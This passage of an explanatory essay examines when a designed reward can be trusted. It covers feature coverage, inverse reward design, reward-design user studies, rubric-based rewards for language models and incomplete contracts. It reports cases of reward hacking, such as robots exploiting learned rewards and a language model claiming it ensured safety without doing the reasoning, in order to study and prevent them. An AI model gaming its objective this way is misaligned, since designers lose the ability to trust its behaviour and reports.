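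When the labels are comparisons, a feature can also vary widely in the dataset without being covered. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), a comparison between two options affects the estimate only through the difference between their feature values. Suppose raters compare pairs of routes, and Rob drives both routes in each pair at the same speed but changes speed between pairs. Speed then cancels out of every comparison, so the data can't be used to estimate its weight. The matrix Λ therefore has to add up the differences between options' feature values instead of the values themselves.

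### What the width means for a written rule

The formula describes weights estimated from data, and Alice's were not, so the small width for grass does not show that her weight of −0.2 is right.

For a written rule, the width shows where the data could have corrected a mistake. If Alice had labelled every observation with the reward she intended, those labels would have been enough to reveal a wrong weight where the width is small, but not where it is large. For instance, if her rule uses only the camera, no amount of checking on the training map could have shown her whether the moisture sensor was the better choice.

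Only the observations in the log that Alice checked are relevant, and it also matters whether she judged whole trips or single steps. Designers often judge whole trips, so the features are totals for each trip. If longer trips always cross more grass, Alice may know that she dislikes some trips but not whether the grass or the delay is to blame. She might easily separate the two by judging the same log step by step.

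### What knowing the features buys

Liu and colleagues tested how much a list of features helps when the reward is uncertain. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has a chosen correlation with the designed one over the base policy's behaviour. In their general method, the worst reward can be any function, while in a linear variant it must be a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. The linear variant excludes many implausible rewards, but the designer has to know the features and whether each one raises or lowers the reward.

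The table gives the average reward under the worst linear reward, scaled so that the base policy scores 0. The first row shows ORPO, the occupancy-based method discussed earlier, for comparison. The researchers computed the worst case once with the features in the designed reward and once with those in the intended reward.

| Method | Traffic, designed reward's features | Traffic, intended reward's features | Pandemic, designed reward's features | Pandemic, intended reward's features |
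|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| General max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

With the designed reward's features, only the linear variant does better than the base policy in the worst case. That advantage disappears in both simulations with the intended reward's features. In the traffic simulation, where the intended reward replaces speed with commute time, the linear variant even does slightly worse than the general method.

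The designed reward for the pandemic simulation leaves out political cost, which has a large weight in the intended reward. The worst-case reward against the linear variant's policy puts its largest weight on this feature. The general method's policy averages zero on political cost, so adding the feature doesn't change its worst case.

Even an incomplete list of features can help. Measured by the intended reward, the linear variant scored 16.46 in traffic and 3.65 in the pandemic, compared with 12.70 and 1.25 for the general method. ORPO scored slightly higher than both in traffic (16.91) but only −1.04 in the pandemic. These are only two simulations with one intended reward each. The protection also depends heavily on the linear assumption. If the worst reward in traffic can be any function with the required correlation, the linear variant's score falls to about −11,900, while the general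 method's falls only to −268.

Liu and colleagues did not use the linear variant for their blood glucose simulation. The simulator offers many measures of a patient's health, but they could not choose a suitable combination without clinical knowledge. They describe the choice of features as an unsolved problem.

### The feature nobody listed

The main objection to the feature test is that it can only flag a gap in the data if the missing feature is on the designer's list. Designers are most likely to leave out features they didn't think of. Suppose Alice lists dirt, grass and target. A lava square has a value of zero on all three, so φ is zero and the width is 0, the best possible result. If she had listed lava, the width would have been 1, even though the log contains no lava.

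A missing feature can also distort the weights of the others. Suppose the intended reward is x + 2u, where u is missing from the list and has a correlation of 0.8 with x. If both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a regression on x alone gives x a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 instead of 1. With 1,000 observations, the width for one unit of x is 0.03. The error of 1.6 is about fifty times as large, and more data do not reduce it, because the formula assumes that the listed features are enough.

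Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced a failure of this kind with a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They fitted a reward model to comparisons between trajectories, labelled automatically with a known true reward, and then trained a policy on it. The policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included information about the food, and 4% of the time when they did not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and the reward model had given extra weight to irrelevant joint angles and movements. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot did not need information about the food to do the task.

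A written rule avoids this distortion if the designer sets each weight according to how much the feature matters. Designers who adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right, as the autonomous driving teams did, may introduce the same distortion themselves.

One remedy is to write a much longer list. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. With help from Claude Opus 4.7, they turned it into a list of 329 separately scored behaviours and repeatedly reviewed the list for gaps. Their reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with the initial weights fitted to language models' judgements.

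Many of the behaviours rarely or never arose in their experiments, so the researchers estimated weights for only 89. The feature test would mark most of the other 240 as poorly covered, which is much better than leaving them off the list. But a concern missing from the constitution may be missing from the rubric too. Gaebler and colleagues warn that changing the weight of a listed behaviour may also shift unlisted ones in uncontrolled ways.

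### Could a learned representation contain it?

Designers may not need to list the features themselves, because language models learn internal representations from enormous amounts of text, and these may already contain a feature the designer forgot. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) use the last-layer embedding of a reward model as φ. They argue that the embedding is general because it comes from this pretraining, while the weights that turn it into a score depend entirely on the preference data. The width then shows where those data leave the weights uncertain. In a test with known true rewards, they found that the width tracked the gap between the reward model and the true reward.

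They also apply the worst case to a policy's average features instead of to each answer separately. In the sensor example, suppose a policy produces cases with features (1, −1) half the time and (−1, 1) the other half. Each case has a width of 1.41, but any weights that overrate one underrate the other by the same amount, so the policy's average reward has no uncertainty. Penalising each case separately would therefore be needlessly pessimistic.

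Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and adds a constant to the error bound, but they drop that constant when they compare answers. The theorem gives no guarantee for a real network whose embedding lacks the important feature. If a harmful answer and a harmless one have almost the same embedding, they get almost the same score and width, whatever the weights are. Their Λ also adds up the embeddings of the two compared answers separately instead of taking the difference, so it would count speed as covered in the paired-routes example.

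Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* how to turn such uncertainty into a penalty. If the uncertainty about a reward follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their pessimistic score is μ − σ²/2β, where β here is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They stress that this score is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate it uses.

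That estimate depends heavily on the representation. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the model's size and starting point matter most. Most earlier work started from a general pretrained model, but the comparison suggests that a model already tuned to score answers would often have been better.

Even if the representation contains the right feature, training may put the weight on another feature that only correlates with it. Tien and colleagues tested this on three robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task and giving the reward model all the information it needed. The table shows how often the reward model picked the better trajectory in new test pairs and how often the trained policies succeeded.

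| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failed policy trained on it above the policy trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the reward, not the training. Results varied between experiments. In the runs described earlier, the feeding robot reached 97% with the food among the inputs.

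In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun very fast. High speed had occurred slightly more often with high reward in the data, and the reward model had learned to reward it. The width might well reveal this, because it grows in proportion to the feature. At 100 times the usual speed, the width is about 3.2 even after 1,000 observations.

The feeding robot's error would be much harder to catch. Almost all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head. The signed difference is a relevant feature and varied a great deal, but mostly on one side of zero. The width formula gives φ and −φ the same value, so with data from the front alone, scoring positions behind the head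 would look as safe as scoring positions in front of it. A test for this error would have to check the range of each feature as well as its size.

These experiments also show that adding features in case one of them matters can make a fitted model perform worse. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs from the reaching task, performance improved drastically, and the more of them they left in, the worse it got. A written rule does not have this problem, because the designer can give an irrelevant feature a weight of zero.

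For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the same fault in causal terms. An answer's representation mixes factors that determine its quality with factors that only accompany it, such as length and style, and ordinary training lets both affect the score. *DynaCF* (2026) points out that many of the proposed remedies correct only for misleading features defined in advance. These remedies therefore need a list of such features too.

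### Features that matter only together

Suppose a delivery robot's log has 500 cases of driving fast on empty streets and 500 of driving slowly near pedestrians. The log covers both "fast" and "pedestrians nearby" well, so a case with both features has a width of √(2/501), or 0.06. But driving fast near pedestrians is the dangerous combination, and the log has no cases of it. If the designer adds a third feature that equals 1 only when the other two occur together, the width for that case rises to 1.00.

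A designer who thinks of the combination can add a penalty for it to a written rule without any data. A fitted model may fail to learn a combination even when it has the necessary inputs. In Tien and colleagues' itch task, a scratch counted only if the robot touched the right place, far enough from the previous contact, and without pressing too hard. The researchers removed irrelevant inputs, used error-free labels, and tried more data and larger models, but the policies still failed. Performance improved sharply once they gave the reward model an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

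Weighted sums of rubric scores have a similar weakness, because they treat each criterion as if it mattered on its own. Grouping related criteria partly corrected this in the medical rubrics discussed earlier.

Adding every combination to the list is not practical. Gaebler and colleagues' 329 behaviours form 53,956 pairs and almost 5.9 million triples. Even with only 20 yes-or-no features, a rule that allows for every interaction has about a million weights, one for each combination. The data can then determine the reward only for combinations they contain, so the feature test becomes a test of data support again. A more lenient test requires assuming that most features do not interact, which the data cannot confirm because the cases that would reveal an interaction are the ones that are missing.

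## Finding out which situations the designer considered

A designer who thinks of a dangerous combination can write a penalty for it even if no log contains an example. This suggests that a designed reward is evidence of what the designer wants only in the situations she had in mind when she wrote or checked it, whether or not the data covers them. Logging many lava crossings would not make Alice's score for lava more reliable if she never looked at them.

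### Inverse reward design

The story of Rob and the lava comes from work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on inverse reward design, a method built on this idea. The robot treats the designed reward as a clue to the intended one and interprets it in light of the environment the designer was working with. They compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

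The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by the intended reward, in the training environment. Both rewards are weighted sums of features, added up over a whole trip. The probability that Alice writes the weights w̃ when her intended weights are w* is then

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where M is the training map and φ̃ stands for the average feature totals of the trips Rob makes on M when it follows w̃. The product w*·φ̃ is therefore the intended reward of those trips. β measures how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she picks a rule at random, and at a high β she almost always picks one that produces the best available behaviour.

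Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that some weights w are the intended ones:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability Rob gave these weights before seeing Alice's rule. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rules Alice could have written. Without it, the formula would favour weights that give every trip a high score, whatever Alice wrote.

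For example, suppose the training map has a short route across four squares of grass and a long route that loses 2 points for extra time. Rob initially assigns equal probabilities to a square of grass being worth −2 or 0. Alice's rule makes Rob take the long route. For simplicity, assume that she was choosing between one rule for each route and that β = 1. If grass is worth −2, the short route loses 8 points, and she would choose the long route with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁸), or 99.8%. If grass is worth 0, she would choose the long route with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + 1), or 11.9%. The probability that grass is worth −2 therefore rises from 50% to 89%.

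Her rule gives Rob no information about lava. Neither route crosses any, so the lava total is zero whichever rule she writes. The lava weight multiplies that zero in the exponential and in every term of Z, so it has no effect on the result, and the probabilities for lava stay exactly as they were in the prior. (This assumes that the prior treats the weights as independent. If Rob thought that lava was likely to be bad whenever grass was, it would learn something about lava too.)

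Computing Z exactly is usually impractical, because it requires solving a planning problem for each rule Alice might have written. In one of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, Rob acts as if Alice had demonstrated β trips of the kind her rule produces, then works out which rewards would explain them.

### Why uncertainty alone does not keep Rob off the lava

Suppose Rob thinks that crossing the lava is worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, and that a detour costs 4.

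| Value of crossing lava | Score if Rob crosses | Score if Rob takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| +10 | +10 | −4 |
| Average | 0 | −4 |
| Worst case | −10 | −4 |

If Rob plans by the average score across the possible weights, it crosses the lava, just as it would have under Alice's original rule. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes this point in a comment on michaelcohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The inference only makes Rob uncertain about lava, so the avoidance has to come from risk-averse planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version samples possible weights and chooses the trip with the best worst-case score, which in the example is the detour.

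The same caution keeps Rob away from good things. If the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold worth 10 points, Rob would have the same beliefs about it and would still take the detour, ending up 14 points worse off than if it had crossed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Worst-case planning doesn't always avoid the lava either, since Rob would cross it if taking the detour meant losing 12 points.

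Rob's choice depends heavily on its prior. If Rob gave the three values probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, crossing would average −5, and Rob would take the detour without any special caution. One reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked what to do about the prior, while accepting that there would be no universal answer. Alice's rule doesn't cover lava, so a belief that unfamiliar terrain is usually bad has to come from somewhere else.

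Unlike planning by the average, worst-case planning also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose Rob measures every option relative to crossing the lava. Crossing then scores 0 whatever lava is worth, and the detour scores +6, −4 or −14. The worst case for the detour is now −14, so Rob crosses, even though its beliefs haven't changed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point. They tried the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and a quantity that reflects all the trips available on the map. The average training behaviour worked best, which in effect makes the robot fall back on what it did in training. They think it worked best because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

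An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to choose between crossing lava and taking a detour. michaelcohen's post describes an agent that is more likely to hand control to a human mentor when the mentor would probably do better than the agent's own worst case. In theory, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and needs help less and less often. But the design needs a mentor who knows what to do about lava. michaelcohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than its mentor, and Shah adds that it might end up always deferring.

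### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on grid maps with 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted how often their robot, Rob, touched lava and compared Rob with a robot that took the designed reward literally.

In the two easier versions, Rob had a working sensor reading for everything that mattered. One version added lava to the test map. The other used two sets of sensors that had always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one set registered as grass and the other as the target. In both versions, inverse reward design with worst-case planning kept Rob out of the lava far more often than taking the reward literally did.

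The two harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, each terrain produced 50 noisy measurements with its own typical pattern. When the reward was a linear regression on those measurements, the results were similar to those of the easier versions. Many weights fit the familiar terrain equally well, and some of them penalised the pattern that lava produces, so the worst-case reward for lava was low enough to keep Rob away.

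Every method did worse when the reward instead depended on the classifier that sometimes labelled lava as a target. Inverse reward design had more trouble because it had to imitate training behaviour that now depended on the classifier's labels, using a linear reward on the raw measurements, while also estimating how uncertain that reward was. This weakness is important because many written rules take their inputs from this kind of perception system.

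No person designed a reward in any of these experiments. The researchers drew the rewards at random in the easier versions and fixed them in advance in the harder ones. Another reviewer wanted to see a realistic task with a reward obtained from a human. The method also fails if none of its candidate rewards is close to the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue values, where a weighted sum of the three colours probably can't express what Alice wants.

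### When the training map is not what the designer considered

Inverse reward design never observes Alice's attention. It uses the training map as a substitute, and this can go wrong in two ways.

Alice may have considered terrain that the training map doesn't contain. Suppose she knows that Rob will meet sand and deliberately gives it a score of 0, because sand is harmless. If the training map has no sand, her score has no effect on Rob's behaviour there, so the method ignores it. Rob remains as uncertain about sand as before and drives around it whenever the detour is short enough. The method would also ignore a deliberate penalty for lava if the map had no lava. It therefore discards the kind of knowledge that made attention look more useful than data.

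The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the training map does contain a shortcut across lava that saves 4 points. Alice's rule has no penalty for lava, so Rob takes the shortcut, and Alice checks only that Rob arrives. The method still assumes she was content with the route. With β = 1 and one possible rule for each route, the probability that lava is worth −10 falls from one in three to about one in 800, and even fairly cautious planning may no longer keep Rob off the lava.

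A situation that nobody thought about does no harm if it made no difference to the training behaviour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that picks flights for Alice. She adjusts its reward until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The training list included an overnight flight, but her reward never made the program wrongly choose it. Inverse reward design infers only that the $7 flight was the best on the list, which correctly leaves open how much she minds flying overnight.

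*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a more general form of this problem. A robot that learns from a person's choice has to assume which options the person was choosing from. The paper finds that the effect of a wrong assumption depends on the kind of mistake, and that some kinds neither help nor hurt on average.

### How experts write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on whether designers behave as the method assumes. Of the 24 reinforcement learning experts surveyed, 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward. The researchers then watched 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, spend an hour designing a reward for a small grid world.

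The agent in this world should spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The experts designed a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The reward was supposed to work for all twelve placements of food and water. Booth and colleagues tested this by computing the best policy for each expert's reward and checking whether an agent following it ate as often as it should.

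83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were as far apart as possible. The program drew a new placement each time an expert trained an agent, and experts tried about four rewards on average, so many experts probably saw only a few placements. Booth and colleagues see the result as support for inverse reward design, because the rewards were good evidence of intent in some layouts and poor in others.

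The study also gives a reason to doubt the formula for how designers choose. In that formula, Alice picks a rule for the behaviour it leads to over a whole trip. But 83% of the experts talked about ranking the four states by how good they were, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. This ranking is quite sensible, but with these rewards the agent stays at the water and drinks forever, because it earns 0.3 at every step without risking a trip to the food.

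If a robot assumed that this expert chose the numbers for the behavior they would produce, it would conclude that endless drinking was roughly what the expert wanted. It would do better to treat the numbers as ratings of individual states. Designers probably differ in which of these they intend, so a method that infers intent from a reward may need information about what its designer thought the numbers meant.

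The expert's mistake also shows that considering a situation doesn't guarantee scoring it correctly. Every expert in the study had to think about being hungry but not thirsty, because its reward was one of only four numbers to set. Even in the easiest layouts, 17% of the rewards were wrong.

Designers also see only the behaviour that their own learning algorithm finds. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. They ran all of these experts' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, the submitted reward did much worse with at least one algorithm than a reward the same expert had discarded. In one case, the discarded reward scored about 138,000 and the submitted one about 1,000. An engineer who approves a reward after watching one agent has therefore not considered what a different agent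 will do with it, even on the same map.

### Asking designers to consider more

Several methods try to improve what the designer looks at. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment. The robot treats each reward as evidence only about the environment it was written for, multiplies the likelihoods, and plans with the average of the resulting distribution. Alice could write one reward for a map with grass and another for a map with gravel, without finding numbers that work on both.

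Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. The new method took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. It also reduced regret by 69.8% on environments the participants hadn't seen. Regret is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible score under the intended reward.

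The benefit was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five relevant terrains. With only two terrains per map, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. The maps that took longest were often the most informative. If only a few rewards produce the right path on a map, finding one takes more work but reveals more about what the designer wants.

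However, the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, because Ratner and colleagues showed them the ideal path and asked for a reward that would produce it. This made the comparison fair, but it means the experiment tested whether people could express a known intention, not whether they would have thought of the right situations.

Mindermann and colleagues have the program ask questions. In the flight example, it offers Alice two rewards that ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would pick neither flight from the full list, but her answer shows how much she minds flying overnight. The program selects questions by estimating how much it will learn from each. It looks for questions where it can't predict her answer but expects her to be sure of it.

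In simulations with up to 20 questions, small sets of options led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Carefully selected questions did much better than random ones. But the simulated designer answered using the same formula that the robot used to interpret the answers. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that real designers would fit the formula less well. Mindermann and colleagues also say that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so Alice would never get a question about lava.

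In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the designer writes a reward, and the robot searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one where another reward from her would be most informative. The robot proposes that environment, she revises the reward, and the cycle repeats. If she notices a missing feature, she can add it, and the robot reinterprets all her earlier rewards with that feature included.

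He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. In tests with simulated designers, the method produced better rewards than picking environments at random or the most crowded ones. Some of the useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other cars.

They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The proposed environments led to the fewest violations of seven written criteria, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The experts' ratings also revealed failures that broke none of the seven, which a company would have missed if it searched only for violations of its written criteria. In several of these failures, the car narrowly avoided a collision.

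This is probably the most useful of these methods for someone who wants to know where a reward can be trusted, because it looks for situations the designer would otherwise have missed. But the search can find only what the simulator can produce, so the robot can't propose a situation with lava unless someone has put lava in the simulator. He and Dragan say the method works best when the collection includes all the scenarios the robot will meet after release, and otherwise the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

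### Applying the idea to language models

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply parts of this approach to language models. They estimate a range of possible rewards for a model instead of a single one. They compare the outputs of a model trained to be less toxic with those of the original model, and infer which weights on the text's features would explain the difference. Each weight starts with a bell-curve prior centred on zero. If a feature never differs between the paired outputs, its weight keeps that prior, as the lava weight does.

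The resulting uncertainty can flag prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. When Bou and colleagues used the inferred reward to train the original model, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. But they infer the reward from outputs rather than from a rule somebody wrote, and their method doesn't represent what a designer considered, so it is closer to the feature test than to a test of attention.

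*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to inverse reward design. It describes a written rubric as one literal estimate of the criteria its author meant. A model can exploit the gap between the rubric and those criteria, for instance by stating that it has ensured safety without doing any of the reasoning. The survey suggests training on several plausible wordings of the rubric, so that a trick that works on one may fail on another. This should help with careless phrasing but probably not with omissions, because paraphrases of a medical rubric that never mentions pregnancy won't mention it either.

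Other systems use a language model to find the flaws. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) considers a model whose instructions include a rubric with a loophole, and explores refining the rubric during use. *AMARIS* (2026) revises rubrics during training. It prompts a model to examine an output, name the flaw in the rubric that may have encouraged it, and recommend a change. In one example, the rubric rewards long-winded answers, and the suggested change is to subtract a point for any answer longer than three paragraphs unless the user asked for a longer one. The system can't reword some of the rubric's criteria.

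In such systems, the model considers the situations instead of the designer, and its judgement is evidence of what she wants only if it predicts her preferences well. Sometimes a language model also writes the reward, as in the loop that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines. The person may then have contributed little more than a short description of the task.

On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of that paper's researchers watched videos of the policies and judged all nine unnatural. They then wrote one policy by hand that hopped facing backwards and another that rocked in place, and both scored about as well. So the benchmark's reward also failed to capture ordinary walking and crawling, although people had presumably thought about both.

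The study also shows that watching a situation isn't always enough to judge it. On simple robot-arm tasks, the researchers' ratings of whether the robot had completed the task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score. On tasks that involved helping a patient, the correlation was only 0.36. In one of these, the robot scratched an itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so a designer who approved the clip would have considered the situation and still missed the problem.

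### What silence means in a contract

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem for decades, because nobody can write a contract that covers everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare incomplete contracts with designed rewards, which they say may be accurate in the circumstances the designer thought about and wrong elsewhere. They regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

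Contracts can have gaps for several reasons, and only some involve a failure of attention. The parties may not have foreseen an event. They may have foreseen it but decided that writing a clause wasn't worth the effort, or that no court could verify what happened. They may also have left the matter open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Reward designers have similar reasons. An engineer may know that her robot will meet snow but leave it out because she plans to revise the reward before winter. Her reward shouldn't be trusted in snow, even though she has considered it.

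A designer may even leave out something she could easily measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on jobs with several parts, some of which are hard to measure. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. By the same reasoning, a designer might deliberately give speed a low weight in a self-driving car's reward because she can't reliably reward the car for being considerate to other drivers. The low weight wouldn't mean that she cares little about speed.

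Contracts work despite their gaps because other rules fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom add an implied term about not breaking things. A robot rewarded for each box would knock the vase over.

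This challenges the attention test, because the worker knows what the employer wants even though the employer never thought about vases. If an AI system could draw on the same background knowledge, it could often be right about situations that its designer never considered, and it would have options besides trusting the reward or assuming the worst. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of one another, so they may be able to supply some of these implied terms.

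Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn against building a fixed list of norms into the system, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold medical equipment for an emergency, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to the patients. The system would have to learn how people work out which norms apply in a particular case, and a mistake in that reasoning would be another way to get the reward wrong.

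### Records that could stand in for attention

Nobody can observe what a designer had in mind, and designers' own memories are unreliable. A test of which situations a designer considered therefore has to use records, and at present these are often poor. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten papers on self-driving cars and found that only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip. For the other nine, the researchers had to write to those papers' authors. Papers that leave out such details are unlikely to list the situations the designer considered.

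The best record of which situations the designer considered is probably a set of test cases, each with the resulting behaviour and a person's judgement of it. He and Dragan's procedure produces something like this as a by-product, since every round adds an environment and a reward revised to suit it. A large automatic test suite is weaker evidence. The agent may have passed 10,000 scenarios, but if nobody watched them, the results show only what the people who wrote the pass criteria had thought of.

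Design notes can record why a weight is zero, which tests can't show. A note reading "sand is harmless" would settle the question that the training map left open, and one reading "snow not handled yet" would warn people not to rely on the reward in winter. A written specification can cover many more situations than anyone could test. But specifications often contain clauses copied from an earlier project, and a general phrase such as "all weather conditions" doesn't prove that anybody thought about freezing fog.

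Records also go out of date. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, points out that reward design assumes an environment that stays stable and matches the real one. A designer may have thought carefully about city traffic, but before electric scooters became common, so her notes should say when she wrote them and what she assumed.

A designer may also consider some situations more closely than others. Alice may have studied one map for an afternoon and glanced at another for a few seconds, and a simple list of maps would not show the difference. The methods described above use a single β for every environment, but each environment could have its own, with a higher value where the designer looked more closely. In the earlier example, β = 1 raised the probability that grass is bad from 50% to 89%. With β = 0.1, for a map she barely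 looked at, it would rise only to 59%, and with β = 3 it would reach 99.8%. Somebody would still have to choose these values, and there is no established way to convert time spent studying a map into a value of β.

Even a complete record of what the designer considered would not correct the designer's mistakes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes a score for how well a reward matches a person's stated preferences, and warns that the score may mislead if those preferences don't reflect what the person believes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems exploited flaws in their objectives, advises developers not to trust a new objective even after extensive testing. The record is therefore more useful for finding situations the designer missed than for certifying the reward in those the designer considered. If freezing fog appears nowhere in the tests,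 notes or specification, for example, there is good reason to check how the reward handles it before relying on the reward there.
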